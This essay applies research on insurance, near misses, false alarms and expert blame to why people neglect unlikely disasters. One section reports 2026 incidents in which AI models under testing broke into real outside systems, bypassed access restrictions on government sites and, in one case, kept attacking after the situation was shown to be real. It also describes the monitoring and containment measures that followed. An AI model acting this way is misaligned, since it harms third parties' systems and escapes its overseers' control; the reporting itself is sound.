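Paul Slovic and colleagues ran the best-known laboratory test, in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977). Participants imagined urns of 1,000 balls, with one ball to be drawn from each. One urn held a single blue ball, which would lose them 1,000 points if drawn. Another held 250 blue balls, any of which would lose them 4 points. Insurance cost 1 point per urn, equal to the average loss, and participants were to finish with as few negative points as possible. They bought more insurance against the likely small losses than against the unlikely large ones, the opposite of what Bernoulli's formula recommends.

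Slovic's team offered two explanations. People may ignore probabilities below some threshold, or pain may rise more slowly than the loss, so that losing 1,000 points feels much less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. Suppose pain rises with the square root of the loss. Paying the 1-point premium then causes 1 unit of pain. A 25% chance of losing 4 points causes an average of 0.5 units, because the loss itself causes 2. A 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 points causes an average of only 0.03, because the loss itself causes about 32. Even without a threshold, such a person has little reason to insure against the likely loss and almost none to insure against the unlikely one.

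The instructions may also have shaped the result. A player who skips insurance on the first urn finishes with no loss 99.9% of the time, and could easily take that to be what "fewest negative points" means. The players also had nothing real at stake. Kunreuther and Slovic partly answer this objection with a computer game in which people managed a farm for five hours, chose crops, fertilisers and insurance, and were paid according to the farm's earnings. These players also preferred to insure against the more likely, smaller losses.

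Later experiments often found the reverse. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, but used money instead of points and losses per thousand instead of coloured balls. The premium again equalled the average loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in Slovic's urns (points) | Loss in Theil's version (money) | Share of Theil's students who preferred insurance |
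|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil compared several such experiments and concluded that the original preference was an artefact of the urns and points. These students had no money at stake, but economists later found the same pattern with real losses. Participants first earned money, nearly always $60, in a general-knowledge quiz. They then made 18 insurance choices, one of which would count, with any loss taken from their quiz money. When the average loss and the insurer's markup were held constant, people bought more insurance against the less likely losses. Low probability alone therefore doesn't make people turn down insurance, and the urn experiment only weakly supports a threshold.

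### Some people pay nothing and others pay too much

Averages can hide the fact that some people treat small probabilities as zero. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At 1%, the bids split into two groups, as some people bid zero and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The bids split again when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%, and this split lasted through 50 rounds.

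This is better evidence than the urn game. The people who bid zero knew the probability and the loss, and they had 50 rounds to correct a careless first answer. But ignoring a possible $40 loss is different from ignoring the possible loss of a house. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with much larger stakes and very small probabilities, which found the same split: many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters described the probability only vaguely, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more.

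Robinson and Botzen tried to measure the threshold directly in the Dutch experiment described earlier, in which the nine flood probabilities rose from 1 in 10,000 to 95%. The house was imaginary, but 624 of the 1,041 participants knew that one of them would be paid according to one of their answers, at 1% of its value. This incentive made no measurable difference to their thresholds.

Robinson and Botzen excluded 59 people who refused to pay for insurance at any flood probability, even 95%, because refusing to insure against a near-certain flood reflects something other than a threshold for small risks. Of the remaining 982 people, 79.7% would pay something when the probability was 1 in 10,000. Another 13.3% started paying at 1 in 1,000, 3.8% at 1 in 100, and 1.8% at 1 in 20. The other 13 people would pay only at higher probabilities.

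Most of these homeowners therefore had no threshold that the experiment could detect. The amount they would pay may have been very small, since the lowest price on the list was €1, while the average loss at 1 in 10,000 was €6. The answers were also noisy, with nearly half of the 982 offering more at least once for cover against a less likely flood than against a more likely one.

People who worried more tended to have a lower threshold, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.12. It was much the same for people who expected to regret being uninsured, and together the two feelings explained only about 2% of the variation in thresholds. Income and education explained none of it. Participants were asked about worry after they had made their insurance choices, and the question was about their actual homes, although 19.4% of the sample lived where rivers could not flood. The experiment can't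 show whether worry lowers the threshold or whether people who take small risks seriously also worry more.

Even with these flaws, the numbers limit how much a threshold can explain. Only 90 of the 1,041 homeowners, or 8.6%, still refused to pay at a 1% risk, including the 59 who always refused. GAO estimates that 57% of properties in American zones with at least that risk have no flood insurance. The two countries differ, and people willing to pay €1 may not pay what a policy costs. *Exaggerated Risk* also cites several studies in which people chose more cautiously when the experimenter called a gamble insurance. Still, a gap this large suggests that most uninsured Americans are not comparing a known 1% with a threshold and dismissing it. Many probably never consider the probability.

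### The cost of finding out

A homeowner who wants to insure sensibly has to find out the flood risk, collect quotes and read policies. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) proposes that people weigh risks as described in standard economics, but that this search takes time or money, or causes worry. If the risk seems remote, the likely benefit is too small to justify the search.

Their 2001 draft sets out the choice. An owner can ignore insurance, pay a search cost S to learn the true probability and the premiums on offer, or buy from the first insurer without checking. Search is the best course only if it gives higher expected utility than either of the others. Leaving aside the option of buying blind, the condition is roughly

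q × G > S,

where q is the chance that the search turns up a policy worth buying and G is how much better off the owner would be with it.

For Bradt's imaginary house, G shrinks as a flood becomes less likely. If the chance of a flood is 1%, an owner with $300,000 gains $112 a year from a policy priced at the expected loss of $750. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the same owner should pay up to $8.63 for a policy that costs $7.50, and the gain of $1.13 is too small to justify an afternoon's search. An owner with $100,000 still gains only about $6 at 1 in 10,000, but gains $627 a year at 1%. With even a one-in-five chance of finding the policy at 1%, this owner's search would be worth about $125 in the first year, and what the owner learned would stay useful for longer. The effort of searching can therefore justify ignoring very remote risks, but it is a weaker reason to ignore a 1% chance of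 a flood that would take most of a household's wealth.

The model also implies that a cautious person who trusts insurers can buy without studying probabilities, because in a competitive market the premium roughly indicates how large the risk is. Kunreuther and Pauly accept that people often don't behave this way. They suggest that many expect to be overcharged, and that an agent who works hard to sell a policy may confirm this suspicion, because the buyer assumes the premium pays for the agent's effort.

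Experiments can separate search costs from a true threshold because the experimenter gives participants the figures. If search costs were the whole explanation, nobody in McClelland's experiment should have kept bidding zero. Kunreuther and Pauly also cite a study of risky business decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for the probabilities, even though they only had to ask. High search costs are plausible outside the laboratory, though. Many of the homeowners Kunreuther's team interviewed in 1974 didn't know they could buy insurance or were wrong about the terms.

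### When people overweight small probabilities

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, makes the opposite prediction about small risks. In this theory people multiply each outcome by a decision weight, which may be larger or smaller than the probability. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, summarises the evidence as a curve in which weights exceed probabilities up to about one third and fall below them after that. The version that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about losses in 1992 is

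w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69).

Prospect theory gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%, and a 1-in-10,000 chance a weight of about 0.17%, or 17 times the true probability. Although the theory also assumes that the pain of a loss grows more slowly than its size, an owner with these weights would gladly pay $1,500 to insure Bradt's house, twice the expected loss.

The curve is least reliable for very unlikely risks, which are the ones that matter here. *Rediscovering Risk* warns that near zero "all bets are off". *Flood insurance demand and probability weighting*, which analyses the same Dutch sample, describes a split like McClelland's for very low flood probabilities. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and used them in seventeen standard models to predict whether each person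 would buy insurance, but all the models predicted poorly.

Actual flood insurance purchases do show signs that people overweight small probabilities. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) studied 103,080 American households with federal flood insurance. About 97% paid more than their expected loss. In theory, buyers at such prices should leave part of the house uninsured unless they are extremely averse to risk, yet 77% insured it in full. More than 94% also chose one of the two lowest deductibles, $500 or $1,000. A model in which households overweight the chance of a flood fitted these choices best.

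Many buyers may choose full cover simply because they copy the programme's estimate of the cost of rebuilding their house onto the form. More importantly, every household in the sample had already bought insurance and made a claim. The study covers people like McClelland's high bidders, but not people like those who bid zero. Buyers could therefore overweight the risk of floods while most of their neighbours ignore it.

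### Reading about a risk and living with it

How people learn about a risk explains more of the conflict. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 Israeli students chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read each gamble's outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted.

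One pair resembled an insurance decision, with a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss was slightly better on average, and 64% of those who read the description chose it, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. Only 25 people in each group faced this pair, but the groups also differed in the direction Hertwig's team predicted on the other five, and the average gap across all six pairs was 36 percentage points. People gave a rare event too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learned about it by sampling.

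The main reason is that most samples were too small. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times, and 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data using the frequencies each student had seen, and most choices then fitted prospect theory. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and found that people remembered the frequencies accurately. They argue that the students weighted rare events normally but had seldom seen them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't explain all of the underweighting.

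The dispute matters for remedies, since a published probability can correct an unrepresentative sample more easily than it can change how people weigh what they have seen. It matters less for explaining why people go without insurance, because homeowners' samples are small too. If the risk of flooding is 1% a year, about 82% of people who live in a house for 20 years will never see it flood. At 0.1% a year, 98% won't. Someone who judges by personal experience will usually conclude that the risk is nil, even if they aren't optimistic and don't ignore risks below some threshold.

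Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, apply this distinction to disasters. They accept that people often overweight small probabilities, but think natural hazards usually produce underweighting because people keep receiving feedback, nearly all of it uneventful. Even people who know the official figure may come to rely on their own experience. This fits most of the evidence. When an experimenter states a small risk and asks for a decision, many people pay generously and a minority pay nothing. Homeowners who have to notice the risk themselves mostly go uninsured. But differences in feedback don't explain why McClelland's participants, who all had the same information, split into two groups. The simplest explanation for that split is still a threshold that varies from person to person.

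### Risks of several per cent

If experts put a risk at several per cent or more, few people who accept the figure will probably treat it as zero. In Robinson and Botzen's study, 93% of the whole sample had been willing to pay something by the time the stated flood risk reached 5%. In Kunreuther and colleagues' ten-round hurricane game, where the risk was 4% a round and the damage $50,000, about 63% of the Floridians bought insurance in every round. Both groups were deciding about their own imaginary houses at a clear price, so the results apply less easily to a government or a company.

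A person may still ignore such a risk for other reasons. They may not believe the experts, or they may be thinking of a shorter period, over which the risk is smaller (10% over ten years is only about 1% a year). Disagreement among experts could make people more or less likely to ignore the risk. Vague probabilities made people in the large-stakes experiment more willing to pay, but those people could not choose between experts, whereas someone who hears 0.4% from one expert and 10% from another can adopt the lower figure.

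Personal experience can also lead people to ignore a risk of this size. Most of Hertwig's sampling group took a gamble with a 10% chance of loss. A disaster with a 3% chance each year will not occur in about 74% of decades, and people who judge by the past decade will then see no reason to pay for protection. If the disaster has never happened anywhere, nobody can learn of the risk from experience, so only people who rely on the stated probability are likely to act.

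## How quiet years, near misses and false alarms change behaviour

People who live with a hazard learn about it from occasional disasters, from near misses and false alarms, and from quiet years, which are most years. A near miss is an event that could have caused a disaster but didn't, and a false alarm is a warning that isn't followed by the predicted event. People can see the same event as either one. When a hurricane turns out to sea after an evacuation order, those thinking about the storm see a near miss, while others see a false alarm because they are thinking about the forecast.

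When records are long, one more year should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. A county that flooded in five of the past 50 years has a flood rate of 10%. Another flood the next year would raise the rate to 11.8%, and a quiet year would lower it to 9.8%. A resident who remembers only the past five years, all without floods, would raise their estimate from zero to 20% after a flood, then return to zero once they had forgotten it.

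### Disasters and the quiet years that follow

People buy flood insurance more in response to recent floods than to the long-run record of flooding. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared take-up in American communities before and after floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration between 1990 and 2007. In the year of a flood, the number of policies per person rose 8% above its level the year before. It peaked a year later at 9% above that level, so a town with 100 policies before the flood would have had about 109. Take-up then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

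Price can't explain why more owners bought flood insurance after a flood, because the government charged almost the same premiums before and after. Some owners may have had no choice, since those who accept certain federal disaster aid must then buy insurance. But take-up also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The size of that rise didn't depend on how far away the flood was or on whether the flooded community had a similar flood history. Owners in the dry communities seem to have reacted to the news coverage without considering what it implied about their own risk.

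Gallagher also simulated how owners would have behaved if they had used 50 years of flood records, but the simulation could not reproduce the rise and fall in insurance take-up. A model that gave recent floods more weight fit better. Meyer and Kunreuther call this bias amnesia, but the people who remembered the flood may have moved away. Take-up fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly flat in shrinking ones, as it would if newcomers had never heard about the flood. But counties with high and low in-migration did not differ significantly. Gallagher had only community totals and so could not tell whether a particular owner had forgotten the flood or left.

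*Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) followed individual policies instead. About half of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001 had ended within two years. Moving house ends a policy, and an average of 15.6% of people in census surveys had moved in the past year. The right-hand column below shows how many policies would have survived if households had moved at that rate and nobody had cancelled for any other reason.

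| Years after purchase | 2001 policies still in force | Expected if only moving ended policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 49% | 71% |
| 3 | 39% | 60% |
| 5 | 29% | 43% |
| 8 | 20% | 26% |

Most of the gap opens in the first two years. After the third year, only about 13% of the remaining policies ended each year, which is less than the general rate of moving. Homeowners move less often than renters, so some long-standing customers must still have cancelled. But the typical pattern looks more like one group trying insurance briefly and another keeping it than like memories slowly fading. That would also explain why, according to the magazine Resources, close to 30% of single-family policies in force in 2012 were more than six years old.

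Banks may fail to check that borrowers renew compulsory flood insurance, which could explain some early cancellations. But policies lapsed about as fast outside the high-risk zones, where insurance was not compulsory. The similarity also suggests that few owners considered the probability of a flood when deciding whether to renew.

After Hurricane Katrina and two other major storms in 2005, the number of flood insurance policies grew by 14.3% in one year, compared with at most 4% in the other years studied. Only 48% of the policies that began in 2006 were still in force three years later, slightly less than for policies that began in 2005. Owners who made a small claim in their first year kept their insurance longer than those who made none, perhaps because they had seen it pay out. Those with very large claims dropped it sooner. Their houses may have been unliveable, or they may have believed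 that a flood this year made one next year less likely (the gambler's fallacy).

### Near misses

A disaster requires both a threat and a failure of the defences against it. People behind a levee have some reason to trust it after it holds back a high river. If a hurricane turns away just before reaching them, they learn that hurricanes come close, but nothing about whether the levee would have held.

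Suppose a town has had two hurricanes in 20 years, one of which did damage. Its record suggests a 5% chance of damage each year. If a third hurricane passes harmlessly in year 21, the estimate falls to one in 21, or 4.8%, the same as after a year with no hurricane. A near miss of a familiar kind is therefore no better reason to relax than a quiet year. If people had doubted that the threat could arise, a near miss should make them more worried.

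Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested what people infer from near misses. ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes their first experiment, in which about 100 MBA students and people with an interest in risk imagined having just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard of a near miss the previous year, and another heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. According to Newswise, people who heard of a near miss chose less flood insurance, and some chose none. In a second experiment, people who had escaped by chance were less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same choices as everyone else.

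The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls a near miss "resilient" if people take it as proof that they were safe, and "vulnerable" if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. If a tree stops a mudslide just short of a house, people could see it either way. They are more likely to take precautions when told about the harm that nearly occurred than when the same event is described as harmless.

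In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard of none. They also felt more optimistic in general, although their willingness to take risks had not changed. Dillon's essay emphasises instead that a near miss changes how dangerous the consequences seem without changing the estimated likelihood. If so, repeating the official probability to people who have just escaped harm will do little good.

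These houses and storms were imaginary, and the effect was weaker in real evacuations. In 1996 many South Carolinians left home ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened them later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions, according to a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter described in Dillon's essay. Someone watching an approaching hurricane has fresh information about that storm, which may outweigh the memory of the last one.

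*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even though chance helped to prevent the failure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described an example in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damaged seals in the shuttle's boosters after several earlier flights, but every flight had landed safely, and managers came to accept the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed and all seven crew members died. Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance", defined in the newsletter *Disaster Incubation* as the gradual growth of a work culture that accepts or overlooks certain risks.

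Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Those 24 flights could not show that the booster rockets' seals were safe, and the damage found on seals after earlier flights was direct evidence that they were not working as designed.

In normalization, a group changes its standard and judges the next departure against the new one, which goes further than one person's relief at a lucky escape. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, finds the same process in medicine, where staff can violate recognised standards for years. Most shortcuts harm nobody, so the people who take them keep seeing apparent evidence that the rule was unnecessary.

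### False alarms

False alarms are a normal result of cautious forecasting. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington, in which 354 students played the role of a company that kept roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty. Under the cost–loss rule, the company should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%, because the expected penalty is then more than $1,000. A forecaster who recommends salting at 21% will raise a false alarm nearly four times in five, even though the advice is good.

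At the normal level of caution, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt roads (64%) were false alarms. In a more cautious version, 38 of 56 (68%) were. Students who received the more cautious advice followed it less, trusted it less and earned less. LeClerc and Joslyn call the effect moderate, but the two versions differed little. Following the 11 extra recommendations would have cost $11,000 and averted $10,000 in penalties, so the second version was only slightly too cautious.

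Stating the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. If the night turns out mild, advice to salt the roads looks like a mistake when it came without a probability, but someone who knew the chance of freezing was 30% can see that a mild night was always more likely.

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes it possible to test whether false alarms lead to more casualties. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more. They also found that longer notice saved about as many people as fewer false alarms did, so the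 weather service had little to gain by trading one for the other.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. They surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and compared the answers with each county's warning record. Neither the county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

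One of the two studies measured deaths, while the other, a survey, relied on people's own reports of what they did. The survey may also have had trouble detecting an effect because the counties' false-alarm records varied so little. False alarms made up 87–88% of warnings in the average respondent's county, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. People's beliefs about local false alarms were unrelated to the actual record, which is the survey finding hardest to reconcile with the cry-wolf theory. If residents don't know how often the warnings are wrong, they can't be consciously discounting them for that reason.

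Simmons and Sutter controlled for tornado strength and warning time, but places with many false alarms could differ in other ways that matter. Lim and colleagues, however, cite an earlier survey of 804 people in which a county's false-alarm record predicted protective action but not beliefs. They also count the salting experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because lowering the false-alarm rate below normal did not significantly improve compliance. Compliance could still fall when the rate rises. Together, the studies support a modest effect that varies from case to case and is far smaller than the fable implies.

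### When protection works

A warning can also look false because people heeded it. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. There were few serious failures on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax.

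After the repairs, a quiet New Year was likely whether or not the danger had been real, so it could not settle the question. Computers that nobody had repaired gave better evidence. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was real, and that if it was, these computers had only a 20% chance of running normally. Seeing them run normally should have lowered that 50% to about 17%.

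Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy, did much less to prepare and also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that its makers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. The faults that engineers found and fixed during 1999 are also evidence that the repairs were needed, although the public never saw them cause trouble.

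The paradox also makes bad warnings hard to discredit. Anyone who sells a useless precaution can claim credit when a disaster doesn't happen, so the claim that "it would have been worse" needs the same kind of comparison with people who did nothing.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's incident involved several models, including Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the systems they attacked were real.

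Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and found three such incidents, but missed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the fourth happened in January and was discovered only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an outside research organisation. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. If someone had noticed the January break-in at the time, Anthropic could have checked the partner's other tests months earlier.

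Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found no other incident as serious. Its own model Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, so the search relied partly on the kind of system under investigation. Staff also found that models had made use of other faulty test set-ups, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

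On 9 October Anthropic reported less serious behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and got round restrictions on data that required payment or permission. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). The disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

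Both of Dillon's interpretations appear in the September assessment. Anthropic wrote, reassuringly, that the models' actions "remained within a narrow scope", that the models had never tried to hide what they did and had sometimes tried to stop, and that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. More worryingly, when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic published that transcript for others to study.

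If Anthropic had counted these events as successes, it would have had little reason to widen its search so far or to give up live web access in its own tests. Its response on test security therefore looks like learning. It is harder to judge whether the company has learned why the models keep working around limits. The new measures stop a model from getting out of a test without necessarily making it less inclined to try. A month after calling the earlier misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, Anthropic reported milder rule-breaking, including during its own internal use. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company's own reports, although METR's access makes them easier to check.

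How much the incidents should worry someone depends on what that person doubted before. Suppose a sceptic thought there was a 20% chance that capable models will break rules to finish a task, and that such incidents were ten times more likely if that was true. The sceptic should now put the chance at about 71%. A reader who was already sure that models break rules, and doubted only that people could contain the models, might reasonably feel slightly better, because people did regain control in these cases.

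### Would a warning shot change anything?

People who worry about AI sometimes hope for a "warning shot", an incident bad enough to make governments and companies act but small enough to recover from. The 2026 incidents led to some action within months, but break-ins with little visible damage are the kind of near miss that made Dillon's participants feel safer. A more harmful incident might not have a lasting effect either. Even after televised floods that destroy houses, insurance take-up rises by about 9%, and the increase disappears within a decade.

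Governments may not drop precautions as readily as households do, because a law stays in force until someone repeals it, while a homeowner has to decide every year whether to renew a flood policy. Congress passed the flood insurance requirement for mortgage borrowers in 1973, the year after Tropical Storm Agnes, and it still applies more than 50 years later. A company that bans live web access on its own initiative is more like the homeowner, since it can lift the ban whenever the incidents no longer seem so alarming.

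## Why experts stay silent and officials put off protection

The habits described so far lead people to misjudge or ignore a risk. Someone who judges the risk correctly may still do nothing, because giving a warning can damage their reputation, and because the official who pays for protection may have left office before it is needed.

### The reputational cost of warning

An expert who warns of an unlikely disaster will probably look wrong. If the chance is 5%, nothing happens 19 times out of 20, and people who paid for precautions may blame whoever asked for them. In 2024 Lucius Caviola, Matthew Coleman, Christoph Winter and Joshua Lewis reported ten studies, with 5,342 participants in total, on whether the prospect of looking wrong and being blamed keeps people quiet.

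In one study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a new virus emerging within three years and killing millions. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. By the cost–loss rule, the vaccine is worth buying if the virus would do more than $200 billion of damage, and the damage from millions of deaths would surely exceed that. Half knew their names would be public if they warned, and half knew they would stay anonymous. On a seven-point scale of how likely they were to warn, the public group averaged 4.56 and the anonymous group 5.25. The public group was also much more afraid of blame (4.12 against 2.90).

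The gap is about two thirds of a point, and even the public group leaned towards warning. Fear of blame seems to discourage some people without silencing most of them. But these participants had no real career at stake, and an expert who risks one may be more cautious.

The effect is stronger for unlikely disasters. Another 539 Americans imagined that they were going to warn the public about a storm under their own names, but could give up a quarter of a month's income to do it anonymously. The storm was either very unlikely (1%) but would kill 100 million people, or almost certain (99%) but would kill one million, so the expected deaths were almost the same. People were more willing to pay when the storm was unlikely (3.67 against 3.24), and more afraid of blame. A Chinese sample was more willing to pay for anonymity in both cases. In the United States, 498 elected local officials imagined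 writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. They too preferred anonymity more strongly when the loss was unlikely. In these comparisons the unlikely loss was also 100 times larger, so some people may simply have worried that such a big claim would sound alarmist.

Some simple arithmetic shows why low probabilities should matter. Suppose an expert cares only about blame, and would suffer an amount F for a false alarm and an amount M for keeping quiet before a disaster. Warning costs the expert (1 − p) × F on average and silence costs p × M, so the expert warns only if

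p / (1 − p) > F / M.

An expert who cares only about avoiding blame, and who finds blame for a false alarm as bad as blame for silence, will stay silent about any disaster that is less likely than not. For this expert to warn of a disaster with a 5% probability, blame for silence would have to be at least 19 times as bad as blame for a false alarm. At 1%, it would have to be at least 99 times as bad. Real experts also care about the people in danger, which makes them more willing to speak. But the blame calculation leaves out what the precaution costs and how much harm it would avert, so an expert may wait for a much higher probability than would be best for society.

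The fear of blame is realistic. In another of the studies, people judged a warning less justifiable when the disaster failed to happen, even though no one knew the outcome when the expert gave the warning. Judges and lawyers also showed this tendency, which psychologists call outcome bias. People blamed the expert less if the warning had stated how unlikely the disaster was. People were also more willing to warn if someone else had already done so, so the first person to speak takes the greatest risk and makes it easier for others to follow.

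Caviola and his co-authors suggest letting experts warn anonymously through an institution that publishes their evidence and describes their expertise. Anonymity would make speaking up less risky, but outsiders would find it harder to check an expert's past forecasts and financial interests. Some penalty for false alarms is still useful, because without one there would be more predictions like Iben Browning's. Ideally, people would penalise experts for claiming a 50% chance when the evidence supports a probability near zero, but forgive them when an event they gave a well-founded 5% chance doesn't happen.

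### The L'Aquila trial

An Italian court briefly made it far more dangerous for experts to reassure people than to alarm them. Small tremors had been shaking L'Aquila for a couple of months when a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck on 30 March 2009. The head of Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting of experts for the next day. They reportedly concluded that a swarm of tremors did not raise the risk of a major earthquake and that no action was needed, according to Physics World's *L’Aquila verdict quashed*. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told the press that according to scientists "there is no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". Most seismologists consider that statement incorrect, as Scientific American's *California Seismologist Testifies against Scientists in Italy Quake Manslaughter Trial* noted. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake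 killed 309 people.

Giampaolo Giuliani believed that a build-up of radon gas meant an earthquake was imminent, and urged people to leave their homes. The local authorities reported him to the police for scaremongering, and he had to take his predictions off the internet (Eldred, 2009, *Prophet without honour*). A judge later dropped the case. The complaint concerned an alleged prediction for Sulmona, a different town, a week before the actual earthquake (Blitz Quotidiano, *Anticipo il terremoto assolto non creo allarme*). Giuliani's warning was therefore not clearly a good one, and nobody can yet predict the size, place and time of an earthquake (Yu, 2022, *Distributing epistemic and practical risks*).

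Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six of the experts with manslaughter. According to Eos, the prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring residents, and so contributing to 29 of the deaths, but not of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested.

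An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals a year later (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015)). Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, thought the appeal's result was appropriate because the scientists' analysis was technically correct. But she told Physics World that seismologists need to take responsibility for how their information reaches the public.

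The convictions seem to have changed behaviour well before the appeal. On 31 January 2013, after a week of tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, local authorities advised thousands of residents to sleep in their cars or in emergency shelters, and emptied hospitals and care homes. No earthquake came. In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013), the head of Civil Protection called the alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman said that scientists who put a risk between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they thought it was closer to zero. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto Garfagnana tweet Comune uscite di casa scossa non arriva* (2013) reports that critics had accused Civil Protection of raising a false alarm after a similar evacuation in the same area in 1985, when no earthquake came either.

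These are officials' impressions of a single night, and the president of Italy's geophysics institute partly blamed poor communication between the authorities involved. Still, they fit the incentive experts have to avoid blame. Once silence can lead to six years in prison, an expert has reason to warn at almost any probability. If scientists always report the top of the range, their warnings help a mayor no more than silence would.

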